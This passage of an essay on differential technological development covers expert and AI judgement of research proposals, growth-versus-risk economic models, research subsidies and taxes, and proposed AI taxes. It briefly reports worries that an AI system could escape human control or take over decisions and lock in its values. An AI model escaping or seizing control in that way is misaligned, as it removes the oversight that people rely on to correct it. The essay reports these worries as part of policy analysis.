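All of these institutions rely on people who can tell good proposals from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested that ability in AI safety research. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers from different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other, agreed on which of two proposals was better.

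Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated 77% agreement on the 92 pairs that remained.

The result is encouraging for panels that talk before they vote, since discussion seems to have done more than make two people agree with each other. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal. But the 77% applies only to cases that the experts found clear. When confidence was medium or weak, agreement stayed around chance even after discussion, as one of the *TASTE* researchers confirmed in the comments on the forum version. A reader there estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so a real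 funding panel might do better.

The test was also easier than the decision a funder of DTD faces, because every proposal was for safety research and nobody had to decide whether a project was protective. Agreement among experts also doesn't show that they are right, since they can share a mistake.

AI models did worse than the experts. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues report that other leading models scored as low as about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Unlike the models, the experts could discuss the proposals, which gave them an advantage.

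AI models do much better when someone can measure the result. The best model in *TasteVal* (2026) beat human experts at designing experiments with measurable outcomes. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. For now, a funder could reasonably use AI to improve the design of a defence it has already chosen, but asking AI to decide which defences to fund is much harder to justify.

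Funders' records are also a reason for some modesty about prediction. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) examined whether eight large research funders had backed topics that later took off. Of all candidate topics, 20.2% took off, compared with 20.8% of those the US National Institutes of Health already funded and 27.0% of those the European Commission did. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a private funder, did best at 34.8%, but its sample was small and most of its successes were in one area of biology. The comparison is a little unfair because these funders were not trying to predict growth. Still, growth is far easier to observe than protection, and a funder's own money helps its topics grow.

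### One mistake or one good decision

If experts and funders often misjudge proposals, the number who must agree before a proposal goes ahead matters a great deal. Under the unilateralist's curse, a single well-intentioned actor's misjudgement can impose a harmful technology on everyone. Suppose that 50 laboratories each estimate the net benefit of releasing a technique, and each will release it if its estimate is positive. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, and the true net benefit is two standard deviations below zero, so each laboratory has a 2.28% chance of wrongly reaching a positive estimate. The chance that at least one laboratory does so and releases the technique is 1 − 0.9772^50, or 68%.

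If the laboratories averaged their estimates before acting, the typical error would shrink by a factor of √50, or about seven. A wrong decision would then require an error of 14 standard deviations, which would practically never happen. Real laboratories read the same papers and share some errors, so pooling would help less than this. Pooling is still the main remedy, along with institutions that can restrain a lone actor, and Sandberg recommends both.

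The same logic favours independent funders for protective projects. In the earlier example, each of ten funders had a 20% chance of recognising a good defence, so there was an 89% chance that at least one would fund it. If they formed a committee that needed six votes out of ten, the chance would fall to 0.6%. Sandberg describes this as the curse turning into a blessing, and concludes that having diverse evaluators can be valuable.

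A funder needs some idea of whether a project is protective before it can choose an approval procedure. People who think geoengineering is a hazard will see someone who funds it as a defence as a unilateralist. The funder can choose a procedure without settling the whole dispute by asking what would happen if the most optimistic evaluator were wrong. A poor air sensor wastes money, so one reviewer's approval should be enough. A modified organism might spread beyond anyone's control, so several independent reviewers should have to compare their reasons and agree before the project is funded.

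Having many funders helps only if they judge differently. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) found that two funders who shared one recipient were 135 times more likely to share another than two funders picked at random. In 2019, 372 foundations gave to Harvard, 284 gave to MIT, and 113 gave to both. This overlap may partly reflect the two universities' fame, but it suggests that a long list of donors contains fewer independent opinions than it seems to. If the ten funders above acted as three groups, each making a single decision, the chance that the defence gets funded would drop from 89% to 49%.

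*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which sharing information improves everyone's ranking of the options but sends too much effort to the leading candidate. In the model, adding explorers who ignore the evidence doesn't help. Sharing the information and reserving some capacity for less popular hypotheses works better. For DTD, this would mean that funders pool what they know about hazards and keep separate budgets for defences, rather than withholding findings from each other to make their choices differ.

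A single agency can create some of this independence by letting individual staff back proposals that divide the reviewers. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, programme directors choose projects themselves. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites a study by Goldstein and Kearney which found that the directors favour proposals on which reviewers disagree, without significantly worse short-term performance from the projects. This suggests that an agency can stop requiring consensus without filling its portfolio with failed projects. It doesn't show that the directors' discretion beats other ways of spending the same budget, and disagreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee that a proposal is original.

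## Is steering better than speeding up or slowing down all of science?

If funders often can't tell protective technologies from hazardous ones, they could change the pace of all science instead. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could do much else. He thought that helpful techniques were too closely related to dangerous ones for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs", and he expected any attempt to do so to break down within a decade. Clancy (2024), an economist who wrote *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is close. But Clancy also offers a reason to think that faster science would favour defence without any steering.

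### Why a lag favours defence

New capabilities are expensive at first, so governments and large companies usually have them before small groups do. At its peak, the atomic bomb project used about 1/500 of US GDP, and only governments have built nuclear weapons. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so the groups that do tend to be small and struggle to recruit specialists. A vaccine developer, by contrast, can hire openly and ask experts around the world to check its work.

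Clancy turns this into a simple model. The stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction *g* each year. Large organisations can use a new capability at once, and small ones *T* years later. A share *s* of capabilities helps defence and a share *o* helps attack. If only small organisations attack, the ratio of usable defensive capabilities to usable offensive ones is (*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*.

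With a lag of 20 years, the multiplier (1 + *g*)^*T* is 1.49 at 2% growth and 2.19 at 4%. Doubling the growth rate improves the ratio by 47% because small groups are still 20 years behind, but those years contain more progress. The improvement is the same even if science yields far more ways to attack than to defend, although defence may then start from a very poor position.

AI could immediately give small groups a fraction *x* of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The multiplier would then be 1 / [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T*]. Clancy's appendix mistakenly has a 1 in place of the first *x*. Substituting his own definitions gives *x*, and only that version reduces to the original formula when *x* is zero. Faster growth still helps as long as *x* is below 1, but the multiplier cannot exceed 1/*x*.

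| Situation | Multiplier at 2% growth | Multiplier at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year lag | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| 20-year lag, AI gives small groups a fifth of what they lack | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| 20-year lag, AI gives them half | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 10-year lag | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 5-year lag | 1.10 | 1.22 |

A 10-year lag at 4% growth is slightly worse for defenders than a 20-year lag at 2%. If AI doubled the pace of science and halved the lag, defenders would gain nothing. Steering instead changes *s*/*o*. Raising that ratio by 50% would help defenders a little more than doubling growth would with a 20-year lag, and it would help even if small groups had no lag.

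The argument assumes that attackers are small. A government with a biological weapons programme also has frontier capabilities, so the multiplier is 1 however fast science moves. The ratio also gives every capability equal weight, so an untreatable virus counts the same as a better face mask.

Clancy moved this argument to an appendix because he found that it probably makes little difference. As a rough guide, he assumed that a year's worth of better science would reduce new biological dangers by the same proportion as it reduces ordinary mortality, about 0.26%. But it would also bring those dangers forward by a year. To lower the total risk of extinction, it would have to cut the annual risk by about 2%, nearly eight times as much. This is because he assumed a chance of about 2% each year that something such as transformative AI changes the world so much that current forecasts no longer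 apply, so a year's delay gives people that much chance of never facing the danger in its expected form.

### When is faster science worth the risk?

Clancy's main argument for faster science is its ordinary benefits. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, mostly by making billions of people very slightly richer and healthier. He weighs these benefits against the chance that science will let small groups engineer deadly viruses.

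His risk figures come from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with good records on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on the risks. The experts' answers imply a 0.023% annual chance of extinction once the dangerous period begins, about 143 times the 0.00016% implied by the superforecasters' answers. If the experts are right, speeding up science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold rises to between 20,000 and 100,000 years.

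Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth. If the experts are right instead, he sees a 50% chance that the crucial discoveries already exist, which would make slowing science pointless. If they don't exist yet, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would bring the defences soon enough. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He calls this precision "a bit of a fiction", and accepts that a 6% chance could still be decisive if the loss were large enough.

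Some evidence suggests that science responds quickly to danger. In 2020, around 4–5% of new papers concerned Covid. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large budget increases after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. But two of these three responses came after people had started dying, as in Nielsen's safety loop. Such late responses are reassuring only if humanity survives the first engineered pandemic, though the forecasters consider a pandemic that humanity survives much more likely than one that causes extinction.

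Clancy concludes that governments and donors should treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pay for each separately. He compares this to cutting taxes to encourage growth while subsidising renewable energy. He makes an exception for unusually dangerous fields, such as experiments that make pathogens more transmissible. Under this approach, funders of general research needn't assess every grant for safety, provided that someone else has a budget for reducing particular hazards. Although Clancy favours faster science, his position is close to differential technological development.

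### Could growth buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the more ambitious argument that speeding up technology usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe. Part of the argument is that faster progress can shorten the time people spend in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing technology carries a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe, and that 50 years of progress would remove it. The total risk is 4.9%. If progress went twice as fast, the danger would last 25 years and the total risk would be 2.5%. If progress stopped, the 0.1% annual risk from existing technology would remain, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years would be 37%.

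The other part is that people will give up more for safety as they grow richer, because an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the model, a society with technology level *A* consumes a fraction *x* of what it could and sacrifices the rest to reduce risk. The annual risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly sacrifice lowers it. If β is larger than α, a society can use the gains from new technology to make itself safer without consuming less than before. Long-term survival is then possible if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence suggests it does.

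At first, people in this model are too poor to sacrifice anything, and the risk rises. Later they sacrifice more and more, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution and income. In their example, today's annual risk is 0.1%, it starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a modest gain for a decade of progress, though it comes on top of the higher consumption.

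Everything in this second part depends on governments buying roughly the right amount of safety, and the evidence on disaster spending gives little reason to expect that they will. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without giving special weight to the distant future. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

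Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In their example, safety improves on a fixed timetable while other technology speeds up. The annual risk after *t* years is (1 + *t*)^*k* × (1 + *t*)^−2, where *k* sets the pace of technology and the second factor is the improvement in safety. If *k* is 0.5, the risks add up to 2 and the chance of survival is e^−2, or 14%. If *k* rises to 1.5, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. Differential technological development is meant to prevent this situation. They also grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than changing the pace of all research.

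Other critics doubt that wealth would lead to safety. According to a forum post titled *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version because it blamed consumption for the risk, when technology plausibly causes the worst dangers. The 2024 model makes the risk depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection. This change doesn't fix a problem raised by a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion, who argued that a rich country may still build dangerous weapons because it fears being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the turn to safety may never come if a powerful AI system takes over these decisions and its values become fixed before anyone recognises that growth is raising the risk.

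The argument about time also fails if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. Fifty experiments that each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe carry a total risk of 4.9%, whether they take fifty years or five. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, the total rises. Good safety policy can offset this when one measure covers many experiments, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. It helps less when every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore treat the effect of speed on this kind of risk as ambiguous.

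In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster technology makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, after which they have to choose between wealth and safety. Nobody has measured whether the world is above or below that rate. The conclusion is an argument against broad cuts to research but not against targeted restrictions, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner support where they would slow general progress only a little.

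### The case for stopping or waiting

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should keep developing AI that could raise growth but might also kill everyone. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. For example, if AI raises growth from zero to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction, a year of AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years' consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about five years' consumption for the United States in 2019.

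If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people would stop only after 50 years of AI growth, when they would be 148 times richer and would have accepted a 39% chance of extinction. If the benefit halves with each doubling, they would stop after about six years, 83% richer, having accepted a 6% chance. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, so the model is more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for making it. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends Jones's work, notes that the case for taking the risk is also weaker if people would get richer without AI.

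Jones disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly about what happens after development stops. In Jones's model, the danger stops too. That may be right for a superintelligent AI that nobody has built, but it is wrong for nuclear weapons and for any pathogen whose recipe is already public. Pausing one hazardous technology can therefore make sense even if pausing all of science would not.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider how fast to adopt a new technology once it exists, with AI as their main example. The technology raises growth, but it may turn out to cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to go back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely. In their example, there is initially a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause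 a disaster. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The best policy starts in the industries where failure would do the least damage and expands as confidence grows.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is slower partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters relatively little.

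Slow adoption makes sense in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because harm can be irreversible and people learn about the danger just by waiting. If people learn mainly by using the technology, they learn little by waiting, and small trials in a few industries would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to future work. They also treat the old technology as safe, but keeping it can be dangerous too, as when a hospital has no treatment for a new virus.

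Acemoglu and Lensman's result is compatible with rapid research because it concerns the use of a technology rather than its invention. Unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries choose freely while banning the most dangerous uses until a set date. A tax could also slow adoption, but a single rate for every industry couldn't change the order in which industries adopt. They add that faster adoption could become the best policy if something prevented misuse, which gives a company that wants to sell AI a reason to pay for safeguards.

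### Can AI put defence ahead?

AI could do much of the work that Buterin's defensive acceleration calls for. It can propose vaccine designs or look for software flaws before criminals find them. Clancy thinks AI may eventually lead to technologies that remove the threat of biological weapons.

In his lag model, giving defenders the best AI systems first increases *T*. An extra year improves the ratio by only 4% when capabilities grow 4% a year, but would improve it by 50% if AI raised that growth to 50%. Supporters of this view should therefore want governments to buy computing power for defenders and to reward AI developers who give vaccine makers and security teams access before the general public.

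The model leaves out the time defenders need to put a capability to use. If that takes *D* years, the multiplier becomes (1 + *g*)^(*T* − *D*). Suppose small groups are five years behind the frontier, but a new defence takes eight years to test, approve and distribute. The multiplier is then 0.94 at 2% growth and 0.89 at 4%, so faster science helps attackers, who don't need clinical trials. Covid vaccines reached the public within about a year, so *D* can be short in an emergency, but a much deadlier virus could kill millions of people in that time.

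Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up in every field. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. Like Bostrom, they think some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against, and they give biological weapons as an example. A faster vaccine programme would also do nothing about their greatest worry, an AI system that escapes human control.

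Barnett and Scher want governments to build the legal and technical means to stop AI development on demand, including controls on specialised chips, and they expect that an international halt will eventually be needed. They admit that this would be difficult to implement, delay the benefits of AI, and not be a complete strategy. Their pessimism about biology is plausible but broad. An engineered virus may be easier to make than a vaccine against it, but clean indoor air would hinder many viruses without anyone having to identify them first. If Barnett and Scher are right, defence is still worth funding, but it can't replace incentives to restrict the hazard, because subsidising vaccines won't stop a company that earns large sums from a dangerous AI system.

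Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think safety can depend on limiting the technology to a few groups. They want a broad set of defences, of which AI alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected approach. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

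Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want research into making drug testing faster and more efficient, instead of treating the delay as fixed. Faster testing would reduce *D* in the extended lag model, and would help most when AI makes new designs plentiful. A government that accepted this argument would put less of any new funding into discovering vaccines and more into testing sites, spare factory capacity and regulators who can review results quickly.

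They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Much defensive work has a checkable answer, such as whether a software patch closes a hole or an antibody binds to a virus. AI could greatly speed up that work, though people would still have to persuade a hospital to change its procedures.

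Resilience has an advantage over choosing technologies one by one because it doesn't require anyone to predict the threat. A water company with a good manual backup can survive a cyberattack, a storm or a faulty update. Resilience is much less useful against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover, so it answers Barnett and Scher only if such a catastrophe is unlikely or slow enough to interrupt. It also requires incentives for different people, mostly those who run hospitals, power grids and local governments. Research grants give them no reason to prepare. Paying them for passing realistic emergency tests might give them one, although politicians would be funding the kind of preparedness that voters ignored in Healy and Malhotra's study.

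## Can taxes and subsidies redirect research?

Companies mostly research what they expect to sell. The theory of directed technical change describes how prices, market size and policy influence that choice. If the theory is right, a government can redirect research by making a hazardous technology less profitable and a safer one more profitable, then leave researchers to find the best projects. It would still have to decide which technologies are hazardous and which are safer, but it could do so for a whole field at once.

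### How research follows profit

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied the theory to climate change. In the model, an economy can use a clean input or a dirty one, such as renewable or fossil energy. Each scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines, and gets a short patent if they succeed in improving them. Nobody pays for the damage from pollution, so scientists ignore it when they choose.

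Three forces affect which field of research is more profitable. High prices attract research to the less developed technology, because its output is scarce. Large markets attract research to the technology more people already use. Earlier inventions attract research to the more advanced technology, because scientists build on them and a given percentage improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a poor one.

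The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty energy. If ε is 3, a 1% fall in the relative price of clean energy raises its use relative to dirty energy by 3%. When scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, clean research earns roughly (*A*c/*A*d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)) times as much as dirty research, where *A*c and *A*d are the quality of the clean and dirty technologies and α is the share of income spent on machines, about a third. Whenever ε is above 1, research therefore goes to the more advanced technology.

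Suppose ε is 3 and the clean technology is half as good as the dirty one. Clean research then earns 0.5^(4/3), or 40%, of what dirty research earns. Every scientist therefore works on the dirty technology, which widens the gap and makes clean research even less attractive. Sandberg describes a similar advantage for technologies that arrive first, which often attract investment earlier and may set the standard that later ones have to meet.

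A subsidy that multiplied the profits from clean research by a little over 2.5 would reverse this. Scientists would move to the clean technology, and the dirty one would stop improving. If the clean technology improved by 2% a year, the rate Acemoglu and colleagues assume, it would catch up after about 35 years. Soon afterwards, clean research would be more profitable even without the subsidy, which could then end.

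If the government waits ten years before it acts, the dirty technology keeps improving, so the clean one is only 41% as good and research on it earns 30% as much. The subsidy then has to be larger, and catching up takes 45 years instead of 35. Including the ten-year wait, the clean technology catches up twenty years later than it would have without the delay.

In one simulation, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a ten-year delay reduced welfare as much as permanently cutting consumption by 8.5%. For this simulation, they assumed that clean and dirty energy are very close substitutes and that people care almost as much about the distant future as about today. The loss is smaller if either assumption is relaxed.

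### Why use both a tax and a subsidy?

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity does to others. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, a factory that gains $70 by emitting it will pay the tax and carry on, while one that gains only $30 will stop. That is the intended result, because only the first factory's gain exceeds the damage.

Such a tax makes people pay for today's pollution, but scientists also undervalue clean research because later inventors will build on their work without paying them. A research subsidy corrects for this directly. A carbon tax alone could correct both problems, but it would have to be much higher, and people would pay it while the clean alternatives were still poor. In one simulation by Acemoglu and colleagues, the initial tax had to be 40 times higher without the subsidy, which is less drastic than it sounds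 because the tax in the combined policy was very low. Relying on the tax alone typically did less harm than delay, so a government that can pass only the tax should usually do so without waiting for the subsidy.

### When can the policy end?

The subsidy in the example is temporary because the clean technology can replace the dirty one. With α at a third, a temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1.5. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, a subsidy can still move all research to the clean field, but economic growth keeps increasing the use of the dirty input, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the economy needs more of both inputs to grow, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

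Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate ε. They tried values of 3 and 10, reasoning that renewable and fossil energy should be close substitutes once people can store and transport renewable energy efficiently. A temporary intervention can still last a long time. With ε at 10, the clean input reached more than 90% of production in 30 years. With ε at 3, this took more than a century, even though all research switched to clean technology immediately.

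Acemoglu and colleagues also considered research that makes the dirty technology cleaner instead of replacing it. In that case the subsidies had to be permanent, and they slowed growth by drawing scientists away from other improvements. The same problem affects safety technologies such as carbon capture, which a coal plant's owner has no reason to keep running once the payments stop.

Close substitutes also make it easier for some countries to act alone. In a working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues added a second group of countries to the model and found that regulation in the richer group might be enough to avoid a global disaster.

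### Evidence from car engines

Expensive petrol makes electric cars more attractive, so it should also encourage research on them. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested this with patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they used only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

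The price of oil is much the same everywhere, but fuel taxes differ between countries and change at different times. Carmakers also depend on different markets. Aghion and colleagues estimated each company's exposure to fuel prices in each country from where it had patented before 1986. If a company had two thirds of its patents in the United States and a third in Germany, American fuel prices counted twice as much as German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. They could then compare how companies responded to different price changes in the same year.

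Aghion and colleagues found that a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. When they used fuel taxes instead of prices, a 10% higher tax was associated with 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. They expected a smaller effect because the tax is only part of the fuel price.

Growing concern about the climate might have increased both fuel taxes and clean research, but higher electricity prices were associated with fewer clean patents, which fits a response to running costs better than general enthusiasm for green policy. A bigger weakness is that the result for clean patents depends on the statistical method. Fuel taxes had no significant effect on clean patents under two other methods, but higher taxes reduced dirty patents under all three. The study is therefore stronger evidence that taxes discourage dirty research than that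 they encourage clean research.

Aghion and colleagues also found the path dependence that the theory predicts. A company with a 10% larger stock of past dirty patents produced 5.6% more new dirty patents and only 1.4% more clean ones. A 10% larger stock of clean patents was associated with 3.1% more new clean patents and no significant change in dirty ones. Inventors also produced more clean patents in countries where other companies had already done a lot of clean research.

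Aghion and colleagues then simulated how fuel prices would affect innovation after 2005. With prices unchanged, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a permanent 40% rise in fuel prices everywhere, it did so in 2020. The simulation is a rough guide, since it assumes companies would respond to such a large rise in the same way as to the smaller changes in the data.

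Public research spending on energy-efficient transport had no detectable effect on clean patents, which surprised Aghion and colleagues and doesn't fit the case for subsidies. The estimate is fairly precise, implying that 10% more spending changed the number of clean patents by between −0.5% and +0.4%. But a 10% rise in a small public budget may be tiny compared with carmakers' own spending, so a much larger subsidy could still work.

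### What did subsidies do for solar power?

A government can also subsidise customers. Solar panels were far too expensive for most electricity grids in the 1990s. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. Other countries introduced similar schemes, and manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the demand. Following the cost curve described earlier, panel costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and lower prices attracted buyers who needed less subsidy.

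The subsidies caused only part of the fall in price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output doubled five times in a decade but would have doubled only twice without subsidies. If each doubling cuts the price by 20%, the price fell to 0.8^5, or 33%, of its starting level, and would have fallen to 64% without subsidies. The subsidies then caused 31 of the 67 percentage points by which the price fell.

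Even that may give the subsidies too much credit. Some of the improvement might have happened without them, for example through advances in the chip industry, which also uses silicon. If each doubling cut the price by only 10% and the rest of the decline would have happened over time anyway, the price without subsidies would have been 45%, and the subsidies would deserve credit for 12 points. The cost curve alone can't show which estimate is right, because output grew steadily over time. Lower prices also increase sales, so part of the relationship reflects the effect of price on output.

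Aghion and colleagues could compare carmakers that faced different fuel prices, but solar manufacturers sell into one world market, so researchers have no unsubsidized market to compare it with. Still, without the subsidies, probably nobody would have bought panels on that scale in the 2000s, when solar power cost several times as much as coal power. The subsidies probably brought cheap solar power forward by many years, which is what differential technological development requires.

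### A tax on danger

Nielsen has considered applying the same idea to AI through a Pigouvian "danger tax". A company would pay for the harm its system might do to third parties, so that the most profitable system would also be reasonably safe. He thinks the idea is worth pursuing, but sees a serious problem in setting the rate.

Governments can't agree even on the damage from carbon dioxide, which is a much easier case. Nielsen gives the official US estimates for one tonne as roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump's first administration and over $200 under Biden. He finds the fourfold gap between the two Democratic presidents even more striking than the gap between the parties.

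Much of the disagreement concerns values. Trump's officials mainly counted damage inside the United States and gave less weight to future damage. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today, while at 7% it counts as about $1. Climate research cannot establish which rate is right, and the same dispute would affect any tax on long-term danger.

A badly estimated tax can still be better than none, so disagreement over the exact price of carbon is a weak argument for charging nothing. In the simplest economic model, the loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. If the true damage is $100 a tonne, a $50 tax removes three quarters of the loss from having no tax. A $200 tax is no better than no tax, because it prevents so much useful activity.

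The uncertainty about AI is much greater. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The correct tax is $1 billion, but if the chance is one in a million, it is $10 million. The experts and superforecasters in Clancy's tournament disagreed by more than this factor of 100, so a tax based on one group's estimates would look absurd to the other.

A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas one AI system may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. Nielsen compares AI to the physics of 1901 to 1932, which seemed beneficial but made nuclear weapons possible. He adds that a danger tax would make people with harmless uses pay for the actions of a few criminals, and that much of the industry would oppose it. He suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on misinformation or security vulnerabilities, and learning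 from each.

### What could an AI tax measure?

American politicians have begun to propose AI taxes, mostly for reasons other than redirecting research. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time stock-based tax on large AI companies, which would start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity. These measures would distribute the gains from AI or charge for the energy it uses, but none would tax a company more for building a more dangerous system.

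The economist Daron Acemoglu proposes research subsidies and tax credits to favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, according to *From Firms to Computation* (2025). Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. They hope to protect government revenue and living standards as AI automates work. Sellers would collect the surcharge wherever customers use a model, so moving the computers abroad would not avoid it. A token tax would be a poor safety measure, because instructions for making a virus might use no more tokens than a school essay. It would also miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

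Computing power is another possible tax base. It is easier to measure than danger, and a tax on training could apply before anyone releases a model. Faivre and Cen argue that taxing early in the supply chain makes sense when harm is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted release of powerful models without safeguards. But a broad tax on training would also fall on companies that adapt a model to make it safer or more useful. Exempting safety work could reduce this problem, but only if tax officials could recognise such work.

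Another drawback is that a tax on computing power might help hazardous technology spread, even if it slows the largest projects for a while. According to the theory of directed technical change, people look for ways to use less of an input when it becomes expensive. With fuel, this lowers emissions per mile. But if computing becomes expensive, AI researchers will look for ways to train equally capable models with less of it, and those methods could make dangerous models cheaper for everyone, including people not subject to the tax.

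A tax on security flaws would target the harm more directly, but a company that paid for every flaw it found would have a reason to stop looking. The government could instead charge for flaws that outside testers find, or for those that a company fails to fix by a deadline. Developers would then earn more by researching better ways to find and fix flaws. This could work for common software faults, but it would do little about an unfamiliar AI capability that nobody knows how to test for.

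Some of these objections matter less if the tax is meant to raise money. Faivre and Cen note that Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI standards and testing. A tax on large AI companies could pay for many more inspectors, and regulators wouldn't have to measure how dangerous any particular model is. In the United States, fees on tobacco companies already pay for some of their regulation. The Senate can also pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws can need 60 votes. The law would have to reserve the money for oversight, or a later government could spend it on something else.

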